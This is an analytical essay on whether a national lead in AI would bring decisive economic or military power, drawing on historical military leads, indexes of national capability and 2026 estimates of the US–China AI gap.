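The lag in Ding's cases arose because firms had to find trained engineers, wait for other inventions and reorganise their work. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent might help its buyer with this. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, redesign a production line and teach the staff how to run it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could become the main driver of its own diffusion in this way, by replacing workers at an accelerating rate. If it did, neither a shortage of engineers nor the training systems that Ding considers decisive would matter much.

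Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Ding, also gives reasons to expect faster adoption that do not depend on what AI can do. The United States already has an integrated national market and plenty of venture capital, and everybody now knows that new technologies can be very profitable.

Even if either argument is right, people may still resist adopting AI. Schneider cites the historian Elting Morison on the ironworkers of 1857, who had everything they needed to start making steel. They hesitated because the new process threatened the customs, skills and ranks on which their security depended. An AI could have planned the new steelworks, but it would have had more trouble persuading the ironworkers to accept it. New firms can avoid some of this resistance by using AI from the start, though established industries can still ask politicians for protection. Schneider worries that very fast change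 would provoke laws that block the technology altogether.

AI could also speed up invention directly, in which case the leader might not need wide adoption. Amadori and colleagues' mechanism requires AI only at a few laboratories, chip designers and data centres. Ding's argument depends on new industries remaining a small part of the economy. If a sector starts at 3% of output and doubles every year while everything else stands still, it makes up about half of the economy after five years. A country that dominated that sector would win under leading-sector theory, and the country's slow adopters would soon be too small a part of its economy to hold it back.

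No past industrial revolution included such a sector. Engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, and computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the inventing. Ding's cases are a good guide to a future in which people remain the bottleneck, as Narayanan expects. They are much less useful for predicting one in which Sytsma's technology feedback is positive and the best AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it.

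Data from the next few years could show which of these is happening. If AI is taking over the work of adoption, firms and countries with few engineers should start to catch up, but so far they have not. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) finds that 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. In Microsoft's data, the gap between rich and poor countries widened slightly, from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 to 12.6 in the second.

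Productivity gains would be stronger evidence than use. If firms that adopted AI agents in 2026 were clearly more productive than similar firms by 2028, a lag of several decades would no longer be plausible. To tell whether invention or adoption matters more, economists could look at where the gains appear first. Ding's theory predicts large gains in countries that use AI widely and have enough engineers to apply it, even if they build no frontier models. If the United States pulled far ahead while most of its firms still made little use of AI, that would support the single-factor model.

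## What past military leads achieved

A lead in AI might bring military gains long before it affects economic statistics, because a new technology can take decades to raise a country's productivity, while a new weapon can win a war in weeks. Four episodes suggest what a military lead can achieve. In the First Opium War, Britain attacked China with better guns and some of the first iron steamships. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every other afloat. In 1940 Germany overran France with tanks, although France had tanks too. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs.

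| | Opium War, 1839–42 | *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | German armour, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | About 35 Chinese killed in action for each Briton | Firepower of two or three older battleships | Total | None in the tanks, large in their use |
| How long it lasted | Decades | Three to five years | Four years | Two to three years |
| Units fielded | 37 British ships and about 19,000 troops, against some 220,000 Chinese troops | One in 1906; at Jutland in 1916, 28 British against 16 German | Two bombs in 1945, 170 in 1949 | About 2,400 German tanks, against more than 3,000 French |
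| What the leader wanted | Compensation, open trade, equal diplomatic status | Command of the sea | Soviet cooperation after the war | Defeat of France, peace with Britain |
| What it got | Money, five open ports, Hong Kong | Command of the sea, by building more ships | Soviet restraint abroad, but no retreat from Eastern Europe | Defeat of France, but no peace with Britain |

Germany made the largest gain of the four, and its equipment was no better than its enemy's.

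### Britain and China

The Opium War began after a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, destroyed more than 1,000 tonnes of opium that British merchants had brought to Guangzhou despite a ban. The fighting was one-sided. At Zhenhai in October 1841, about 2,100 British troops attacked 8,000 to 9,000 defenders and took the city, losing three men.

The most modern British ship in the First Opium War was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that needed only six feet of water and could fight its way up rivers. But most of the fleet were still wooden sailing ships, and China's economy was several times the size of Britain's. Britain won because it could choose where to attack, while the Chinese army had to guard a very long coast and never fought as a whole. In 1842 the British seized Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut the route that carried grain to Beijing. The emperor then made peace.

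The Qing dynasty's weakness also helped Britain. Senior officials were colluding in the opium trade that the emperor had banned, and commanders sent him false reports of victories. Nobody can say how much of Britain's victory was due to its guns and how much to Chinese misgovernment.

Britain's demands were also modest. The Treaty of Nanking gave it an indemnity, trading rights in five ports, Hong Kong Island and the right to try its own subjects in China. The treaty left the dynasty in power and opium illegal, and Britain went to war again in 1856 to get more. In Fearon's terms, the two sides were bargaining over something China could do without.

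### Copying the *Dreadnought*

*Dreadnought* combined heavier long-range guns, better armour and turbine engines. It made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine uses the term "Dreadnought effect" for a new weapon that does most harm to its owner's existing strengths. Suppose a leader has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20. If the leader builds one new ship that makes all 60 worthless, its lead falls from 20 ships to one.

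Germany matched Britain's new battleships within three to five years, although it had seemed badly placed to catch up. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how German yards kept designing old-fashioned battleships until late 1905, even though the navy had known of the new concept since 1903. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, obstructed turbine research and resisted better ships because their cost might break up the political coalition that paid for his fleet. But Germany's steelmakers already produced excellent armour, and its chemical industry made better propellants for the shells. At Jutland, the largest naval battle of the First World War, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets.

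Inventing the *Dreadnought* gave Britain only a few years' advantage. Britain still commanded the sea after that because it had the money and shipyards to build more battleships than Germany.

### The atomic monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but for most of that time the arsenal was tiny. A book chapter, *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, lists two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so 50 would have taken 25 days. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack. Half of the simulated bombs landed more than three kilometres from their targets, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy them.

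The Soviet Union could threaten Europe with about 175 divisions, while the Western allies could muster about ten against an attack there. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in roughly six months. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, an American military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

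Stalin kept what his army already held. Communist governments consolidated their power across Eastern Europe, and in Czechoslovakia the Communist Party seized full control in February 1948. Elsewhere he was careful. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped his demands on Turkey. In June 1948 he cut the land routes to West Berlin, but his forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade the following year.

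*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this caution to the bomb, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. The Second World War had also devastated their country, which was reason enough to avoid another war. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look weak and invite more pressure. At a conference in London weeks after Hiroshima, American diplomats hoped to find him more pliable but found him stubborn. A military lead can therefore make a rival harder to bargain with, even when it makes the rival more afraid.

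Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out that American policy depended heavily on how long the nuclear monopoly would last. The Soviet government carried out its first test 20 months after its own target date, but still several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

### Tanks in 1940

In 1940, France had more tanks than Germany, and many of them had thicker armour. The Germans concentrated theirs in ten armoured divisions, with infantry and artillery that could keep up, radios to coordinate them and air support. France used many of its tanks in small groups to support infantry along the front. France asked for an armistice within six weeks of the German invasion.

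The German plan could have failed. It worked partly because the French had sent their best mobile forces into Belgium, so the main German attack, through the Ardennes, met weaker troops. Afterwards Britain kept fighting, and by 1943 Germany's enemies were using similar methods against it with more tanks.

Two older cases suggest that 1940 was part of a pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz notes that every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct armies quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were experts in battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American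 and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own.

### What it takes to adopt a weapon

Horowitz explains such cases with what he calls adoption-capacity theory, which he set out in a book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). A state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs enough money to buy or build it. It also needs an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. These two requirements affect the balance of power differently:

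- If each unit is very expensive, only rich states can adopt the innovation, and those already ahead tend to stay ahead.
- If the innovation requires a lot of organisational change, established powers may fail to adopt it, and a newer or more flexible military can overtake them.
- If it is cheap and easy to absorb, it spreads quickly, and being first is worth little.

Change is hardest when it threatens what an organisation sees as its main task, or the status of its leaders. Fighter pilots dominate the American air force, which has been fairly hesitant about drones. Money cannot always overcome the difficulty. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate aircraft carriers effectively and failed.

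Horowitz's theory fits the *Dreadnought* well. The ships were expensive, but a navy that already ran battleships could run better ones with few changes, so a rich rival caught up quickly. Tanks cost far less than battleships, but using them as Germany did meant rebuilding an army around them. The theory is less useful for predicting who will manage such a change. Horowitz warns that it is hard to measure whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

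### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that the *Dreadnought* is a poor guide to the present because weapons are now so complex that they are much harder to copy. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of parts, while one from the 2010s has about 300,000. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 parts has 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown more complex, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

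A country copying military technology therefore needs highly specialised factories and laboratories. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to make them. The country also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The United States once lost this kind of knowledge about Fogbank, a material it had made for nuclear warheads. Most of the people who knew how to make it had retired or left, and recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

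Andrea and Mauro Gilli's modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter. China had far more access to foreign technology than Germany had before 1914, and it also had cyber-espionage, but its aircraft was still inferior 20 years after it started. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He added that copying had become much harder but not impossible.

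This evidence comes from only two cases, both involving the most demanding weapons of their time. Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments would not need anti-proliferation treaties if technical difficulty were enough to stop weapons from spreading. States can also buy weapons that they cannot make. The Chinese evidence ends in 2018. China has since built hundreds of its stealth fighters, while the United States stopped after fewer than 200 F-22s. Even inferior copies can matter a great deal if there are enough of them.

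### Why AI does not fit one pattern

These arguments support different conclusions about AI, because only some parts of a military AI system are easy to copy.

A finished AI model is completely written down in a computer file, so it lacks the protection described by a former American defence secretary, whom Gilli and Gilli quote as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A thief who copied a model and had enough chips to run it would get the same performance without understanding how it was built. In this respect AI is even easier to copy than the *Dreadnought*. Rivals can also build their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. Before R1, according to Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, people usually expected the American head start to become a decisive military advantage.

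The machines that make advanced chips are more like the F-22. China has tried for more than a decade to steal the technology behind ASML's most advanced machines. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese engineers had assembled a prototype in a secret facility, using parts salvaged from older ASML machines. Gilli and Gilli would expect both the long delay and the remaining gap between a prototype and a working industry.

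Armed forces then have to put AI to use, and the aircraft carrier may be the best precedent for that. Horowitz distinguishes AI that fits into existing work, such as software that searches drone footage, from AI that would replace a few expensive aircraft with swarms of cheap ones. An air force can adopt the first kind without opposition from influential people, but the second would change who gets promoted and which weapons it buys. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that may be absent in war. A bank can train a fraud detector on millions of past transactions under fairly stable rules, but an enemy will change its behaviour to make the training data useless.

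In 2018 Horowitz considered two futures for military AI. If it came mainly from commercial research, it would spread quickly and narrow the gap between the great powers. If it came from specialised military research, or needed computing power that only the richest could afford, the leaders would keep their advantage. The result is a mixture, because commercial companies build the best models but very few can afford to train them. A leader may therefore keep its advantage in compute for years but its advantage in models for only months. An army with neither advantage might still use the AI it can get more effectively than the leader does.

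### Whether superhuman AI would be another Opium War

A defender of the single-factor model could object that most of these comparisons are too narrow. *Dreadnought* was one type of ship, and the atomic bomb could do only one thing. Horowitz's 2018 article covers only AI built for particular tasks, whereas frontier AI is general. A superhuman AI could improve sensors, weapons, planning and factories at once. It might also work out how to reorganise the army, which would remove one of the obstacles Horowitz considers decisive.

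The closest precedent for such a broad lead is the industrialisation behind Europe's nineteenth-century empires. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), Europe's share of the world's manufacturing output rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900 while China's fell from about a third to 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. To go from three-quarters of China's output to ten times as much in those 110 years, Europe's output had to grow only about 2.4 percentage points faster than China's each year. The 100-fold gaps in income per person in Sytsma's simulations require a difference of about 26 points, so a lead in AI could in principle produce a much larger imbalance in much less time.

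This is a serious argument, and it is why the short life of the *Dreadnought* lead does not settle the question. But the European figures cover a whole continent. Britain industrialised first, and its neighbours followed within a few decades. Industrial power let Europeans dominate societies that lacked it, but no European state dominated the others for long. Europeans had also taken some of the land they held in 1914 long before they industrialised, since their empires had already seized large parts of the Americas by 1790.

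The Opium War is the better analogy only if the lead exists in equipment as well as software. Britain's advantage in 1842 was in equipment it already had on the Yangtze. An AI that designs a superior drone has no military effect until someone builds thousands of them, and China is now the world's largest manufacturer. The leader in AI would need either enormous numbers of robots or a weapon that requires hardly any manufacturing, perhaps a cyberweapon.

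The leader would also have to act before its rival caught up. Britain had decades to do so. Japan faced a similar gap when American steamships arrived in 1853, and it opened its ports the next year without a fight. It then rebuilt its state and industry. Gilli and Gilli report that by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships that were faster and larger than Britain's. A broad lead was enough to force concessions from both Japan and China, but how long each remained vulnerable depended on its own government. If followers in AI need months rather than decades to catch up, the leader must turn its models into usable force within that time.

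Finally, the weaker side would have to lack a good way to hit back and have a reason to give in. The Qing could not threaten London, whereas Russia and China have nuclear weapons. The Qing could also accept Britain's demands and still rule. A leading state that wanted a rival's complete submission would be asking for far more than Britain obtained in 1842.

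## How well single measures of power predict wars and disputes

Historians can find a war to support almost any theory of military power, so political scientists also test theories on large numbers of conflicts. They score each country's power and count how often the side with the higher score won. None of these scores measures AI, but their record is the best available guide to how well one factor can predict who prevails in world politics.

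### Turning a country into a number

The usual number is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientist David Singer and two colleagues introduced in 1972. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, remarks that it is hard to find a study of conflict that does not use it. CINC is the average of a country's shares of six world totals:

CINC = (military spending + military personnel + iron and steel + energy + population + urban population) / 6

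To compare two countries, researchers often use the capability ratio:

capability ratio of A = CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B)

The ratio is 0.5 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as A's superiority grows. Here is how it works for two invented countries:

| Share of world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 12% | 3% |
| Military personnel | 8% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 20% | 2% |
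| Energy consumption | 14% | 3% |
| Population | 6% | 5% |
| Urban population | 6% | 3% |
| CINC | 11% | 3.7% |

Country A's capability ratio is 0.75. Suppose it starts buying its steel abroad, and its share of steel production falls from 20% to 2%. Its ratio drops to 0.69, even if its army is as good as before. Singer weighted all six components equally, so steel production counts as much as the number of soldiers. A badly trained soldier also counts as much as a well-trained one.

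*The Power of Nations* (Beckley 2018, *International Security*) argues that measures like CINC and GDP count a country's assets but ignore its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed and policed. Beckley approximates what is left over by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. By this measure, a country with r times its rival's GDP and n times its rival's population has r²/n times its rival's power. China has about 65% of America's GDP and four times its population, so the formula gives it about 11% of America's power.

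*The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure called surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive. If survival costs $1,000 per person per year, a country with 100 million people and a GDP of $150 billion has a surplus of $50 billion. A country with 20 million people and a GDP of $100 billion has a surplus of $80 billion, so it is stronger on this measure despite its smaller economy.

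The political scientist Mark Souva counts weapons instead. His index covers major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

### What the tests found

The strongest criticism of CINC comes from *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019), which found that the capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) quotes a definition of a militarized dispute as a set of incidents in which states openly and deliberately threaten, display or use force against each other. This can include wars as well as naval exercises too close to another state's coast.

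Carroll and Kenkel then used the same data to build a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which estimates each side's chance of winning if two countries fought. They trained a set of machine-learning models on past disputes to combine the six components of CINC, then merged the models' predictions. The DOE score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio did. They also tried it in 18 earlier studies that had used the standard measure to control for power, and it usually fitted the data better, including data that had not been used to fit the models.

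So the six components contained much more information than CINC captures. But the improvement came from letting many factors interact, rather than from finding a single decisive one. CINC gives each country its own score, so if A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. DOE scores pairs of countries, so A could be the favourite against B, and B against C, while C is the favourite against A.

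In an earlier paper, *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Beckley found that income per person was the best single predictor of victory in 381 battles since 1900. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), material resources such as defence budgets, troop numbers and stockpiles had until then predicted the winners of battles no better than a coin toss. Beckley disagreed with scholars who had concluded that military power must really come from non-material sources, such as democracy, Western culture or good relations between soldiers and politicians.

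Single measures have done better at predicting the winners of whole wars. Souva's index correctly predicted the winner in about 80% of wars between two countries, military spending in 75%, and Beckley's formula in 69%. Naval tonnage, the total weight of a country's warships, did so in 71% from 1865 to 1945.

| Measure | Conflicts | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ratio | Militarized disputes | Barely better than the baseline | Random guessing |
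| DOE score | Militarized disputes | About ten times as good as the capability ratio | Random guessing |
| Budgets, troops and stockpiles | Battles | About 50% | 50% |
| GDP × GDP per person | Bilateral wars | 69% | 50% |
| Military spending | Bilateral wars | 75% | 50% |
| Souva's weapons index | Bilateral wars | 80% | 50% |
| Naval tonnage | Bilateral wars, 1865–1945 | 71% | 50% |

All these measures clearly predict better than a coin toss, but the differences between the last four rows are too small to show with confidence which is best. The standard list of wars between states, from the research project that maintains CINC, has only 95 entries for 1816 to 2007, and many of those wars had more than two participants. A difference of five percentage points therefore amounts to only a handful of wars.

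The data behind these measures can also be wrong. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing and inaccurate figures for military spending threaten the validity of existing findings. GDP figures are not much more reliable. When Nigeria updated its statistical methods in 2014, its reported GDP rose by 89%. Beckley's formula squares GDP, so its measure of Nigeria's power would have risen to about 3.6 times the earlier value.

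### How a measure can be almost useless and right 70% of the time

The apparent contradiction between the results for disputes and wars comes mostly from stalemates. Most militarized disputes end in a stalemate, and a measure of power is little help in predicting which ones will.

Suppose 80 of 100 disputes end in stalemate, the stronger side wins 14 and the weaker side wins six. The stronger side then wins 70% of the disputes that have a winner. Suppose also that several forecasters assign a probability to each possible outcome. Their score is the log loss, a standard penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred.

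| What the forecaster knows | Average log loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often disputes end in stalemate or victory | 0.639 | |
| Also which side is stronger | 0.623 | 2.6% |
| Also which side would win if either did | 0.500 | 22% |

A measure that correctly predicts 70% of the winners reduces the penalty by less than 3%. In wars without draws, the same accuracy would reduce it by 12%. Even perfect knowledge of who would win a decisive dispute would reduce the penalty by only 22%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the dispute will be decisive. A forecaster in this example would also have to predict stalemates to do ten times as well as the 2.6%. Part of the DOE score's success may come from predicting stalemates.

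Battles and wars also differ because small advantages accumulate over a war. Suppose the side with more resources has a 55% chance of winning each battle, which could look like a coin toss in a study of a few hundred battles. If a war consists of 25 independent battles and goes to whoever wins most of them, the side with more resources has about a 69% chance of winning it. Real battles are not independent, but small advantages still add up, and a rich country can replace its losses. Germany, for example, won the Battle of France in 1940 but lost the war to countries with more resources.

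The tests also include only disputes that happened, which probably hides some of the effect of power. If both sides can see who would win, the weaker one has good reason to give way before anyone threatens force. In a hypothetical set of 100 disagreements, the weaker side might concede 60 so early that no researcher records a dispute. If the other 40 lead to war and the stronger side wins 24 of them, a study of the wars would find that it succeeded 60% of the time, although it got what it wanted in 84 of the 100 disagreements.

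Datasets of wars and disputes omit quarrels that never escalated, and some of these omitted cases could support the single-factor model. A leader in AI might never fight a war because its rivals would see no point in resisting. But other omitted cases could count against the model. A strong state may drop a demand because the weaker one cares more about the matter, as in Fearon's comparison of a nuclear crisis to an auction. Researchers cannot tell which kind is more common unless they can count the quarrels that never became disputes.

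### Why naval tonnage worked

The naval result is the best evidence here that one factor can be enough to make useful predictions. A forecaster who knew only the weight of two countries' warships would have picked the winner of a war between them about seven times in ten. That is about as good as Beckley's formula, which uses a country's whole economy, although the two figures cover different periods.

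Fleets probably did not win most of those wars, since many were decided on land. A country with a large fleet in 1900 also had steelworks, engineers, tax revenue and a government able to run long projects. Its fleet was a sign of these strengths, so tonnage could predict victory even in wars that the fleet did little to decide.

The best predictor can also change as technology does. Naval tonnage was a sensible measure when battleships were the most expensive weapons, but after 1945 a country could have a small navy and enough missiles to destroy any enemy. A forecaster who trusted tonnage in 1930 because it had worked since 1865 could have relied on it for only about 15 more years.

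### Predicting which quarrels turn violent

Forecasters of world politics also need to know whether countries will fight at all, and measures of power help much less with that. *The Balance of Power and War* tests this on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. It estimates that a country with ten times its neighbour's CINC has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation in a given year than one whose CINC equals its neighbour's. Being neighbours, by land or across a limited stretch of sea, multiplies the odds by about 23.

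The chapter finds that stronger countries are more likely to start confrontations, but that unequal pairs have fewer of them. It treats this as a puzzle because the first result seems to support the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace and the second seems to contradict it. Both can be true if the weaker country is cautious enough. Suppose two equal countries each have a 1% chance per year of attacking the other, while in an unequal pair the stronger has a 1.2% chance and the weaker 0.3%. The chances then add up to 1.5% in the unequal pair, compared with 2% in the equal one.

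Carroll and Kenkel used the DOE score to repeat a 2008 study and found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing order had most of the power. On this evidence, an AI lead would be more dangerous if held by a state that felt cheated of territory or status than by one that was already getting what it wanted. A forecaster could not tell from a measure of AI which kind of state held the lead.

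Some political scientists think a better measure could not solve the problem. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that war requires uncertainty. If both governments knew how a war would end, they could agree on roughly the same result and avoid the losses of fighting. An outside observer usually knows no more than they do. Gartzke therefore expects researchers to get good at anticipating crises, but to do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

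That may be too pessimistic, because the stakes of a crisis are sometimes visible. According to IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, about 70% of grave crises led to conflict, compared with 37% of less serious ones. Someone who predicted conflict in every grave crisis and none in the others would be right between 63% and 70% of the time. But the gravity of a crisis depends on what the dispute is about, which an index of resources does not measure.

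### An index that got the Cold War wrong

In 1977 the former CIA official Ray Cline published a formula for the power of every major state:

perceived power = (population and territory + economy + military) × (strategy + will)

He concluded that the Soviet Union was twice as powerful as the United States. It broke up 14 years later.

Such a result is possible because the formula's second bracket, strategy and will, has no agreed unit of measurement. Cline had to judge it, and the formula multiplies everything else by that judgement. If two countries have equal material resources and an analyst gives one of them 1.4 for strategy and will and the other 0.7, the first gets twice the power score. In 1977 the United States had recently lost the Vietnam War and a president had resigned, so an American could easily have given his own country a low score.

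The Soviet economy was much smaller than America's by any reasonable estimate. Even if it had been 60% as large, Beckley's formula would have put Soviet power at less than a third of America's, so his and Cline's estimates of relative Soviet power differ by a factor of more than six. Cline could reply that he was measuring perceptions, and that the Soviet Union collapsed from within and did not lose a war.

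Cline's formula covered much more of what matters in world politics than naval tonnage did, but its failure shows that adding factors can make a measure worse if the additions are guesses. This does not discredit every index, since the weapons in Souva's can at least be counted.

### Kitchen's case against national power

In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Nicholas Kitchen (2026), an international relations scholar at the University of Surrey, argues that treating national power as a single quantity makes little or no sense. In his view, power exists only in a relationship between particular actors, and what counts as power depends on what they want from each other, so better weights alone would not fix such indexes.

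Kitchen separates two mistakes. One is to confuse power with success. The United States failed in Vietnam, but few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam. The other is to confuse power with the things that produce it. A bottle of whiskey can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and the effect depends on the drinker and their tolerance. Soldiers and money likewise have to be used, and their effect depends on who uses them, as in Baldwin's distinction between power resources and influence.

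Kitchen argues that no common unit exists for adding diplomats to warships. A total would still make sense if governments could easily convert one resource into another, or if a single issue dominated world politics so completely that every resource could be weighted by its contribution to that issue. Kitchen thinks neither is true, and proposes splitting power into domains, such as finance or technology, and asking how an advantage works in each. In some domains only the leader benefits, in others the size of the gap matters, and in others a country can do well without being near the top. An older RAND handbook, *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, also lists a country's resources separately from its ability to convert them and its proficiency in combat.

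The DOE score supports Kitchen's claim that power belongs to a relationship, because it improves on CINC and is defined only for a pair of countries. The good results for wars count against Kitchen's view, but they do not refute it, because they concern only one purpose, defeating one enemy. Nobody has shown that the same index predicts who wins a trade negotiation.

A crude measure of power can be useful when the differences between countries are much larger than the measure's errors. Kitchen doubts that analysts can combine naval, land, space and cyber forces into one measure unless they first specify what kind of fighting they expect. Yet Souva's measure, which combines ships, aircraft, tanks and missiles, predicted the winners of about four in five wars, even though those wars differed enormously. Kitchen also criticises military spending as a measure because cost overruns, pensions and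 corruption increase it without making a country stronger. These complaints are correct, but spending still predicted the winner in three wars out of four.

Kitchen's case is stronger for the wars that the measures mispredict. *Deficiency of Disparity* examines the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, and attributes their outcomes to doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to move forces to the fighting. Russia was much larger than Japan, but most of its army was thousands of kilometres from the battlefield. In 1904, studying the railway to Manchuria would have helped an adviser to the tsar more than a better index of power.

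### Applying the results to AI

The datasets contain no war in which either side had frontier AI, and CINC includes steel production but not chip production. A defender of the single-factor model can fairly say that a technology able to do nearly all intellectual work would be unlike anything in these tests.

Such a defender could use Kitchen's conditions. Most resources are hard to convert from one use to another, but a sufficiently capable AI could design both weapons and trade policy. If AI became that convertible, and every government cared above all about controlling it, a single measure of national power would make sense. Amadori and colleagues in effect predict that both conditions will be met. Past wars are not evidence for or against this prediction, because no earlier resource has met either condition.

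The tests are also weakest for great powers. Nuclear-armed states have hardly ever fought wars with each other, and tests that use only bilateral wars leave out both world wars. A contest over AI would probably involve allies, chip suppliers and neutral customers. Adding up the power of an alliance's members can overstate its strength. According to PoliSciData's summary, Kenkel and Ramsay estimated how coalitions behave in disputes and found that partners often contribute less than they could, each hoping that the others will do the work. An American-led bloc might therefore be weaker than its combined share of the world's compute suggests.

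If researchers test AI as a measure of power, compute is the obvious candidate, since it is physical, expensive and fairly easy to count. It might well predict winners, as naval tonnage did. But a country with a lot of compute also has money, electricity, engineers and usually a strong army, so compute could predict victories even if AI contributed little to them.

The most informative conflicts would be those in which the side with better AI was poorer and had fewer weapons. These may be rare, because the United States leads in AI and also has the largest military budget. Even ten such conflicts would provide only limited evidence. If the side with better AI won eight of them, the result would support the single-factor model, but a fair coin tossed ten times lands heads at least eight times in about 5% of attempts, and lands on the same side at least eight times in about 11%.

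## The American lead over China in 2025 and 2026 and what it has achieved

The United States has led China in AI throughout the current boom, so there is already some evidence of what such a lead can do for a great power. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the lead. Estimates in 2026 put Chinese models between two and nine months behind American ones. The gap in computing hardware is much larger.

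### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed public measurement comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school examinations, where statisticians estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ,

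chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It estimated that V4 Pro's ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a nearly 60% chance.

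V4 Pro is only about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included unpublished benchmarks, which are hard to train for. V4 Pro scored 90% on a published set of science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on an unpublished programming test they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI is not neutral either, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it may have a political agenda.

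Expressing the American lead as a percentage makes it look tiny. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were within about 3% of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In March the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). A 39-point lead means users prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The percentage gap is meaningless because the scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing how the models compare.

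Measuring the lag in months is more informative, though the result depends on which skills and models the tests cover. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking skills, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises its results for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a separate estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

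| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| AI Security Institute, most of 2025 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 10 |
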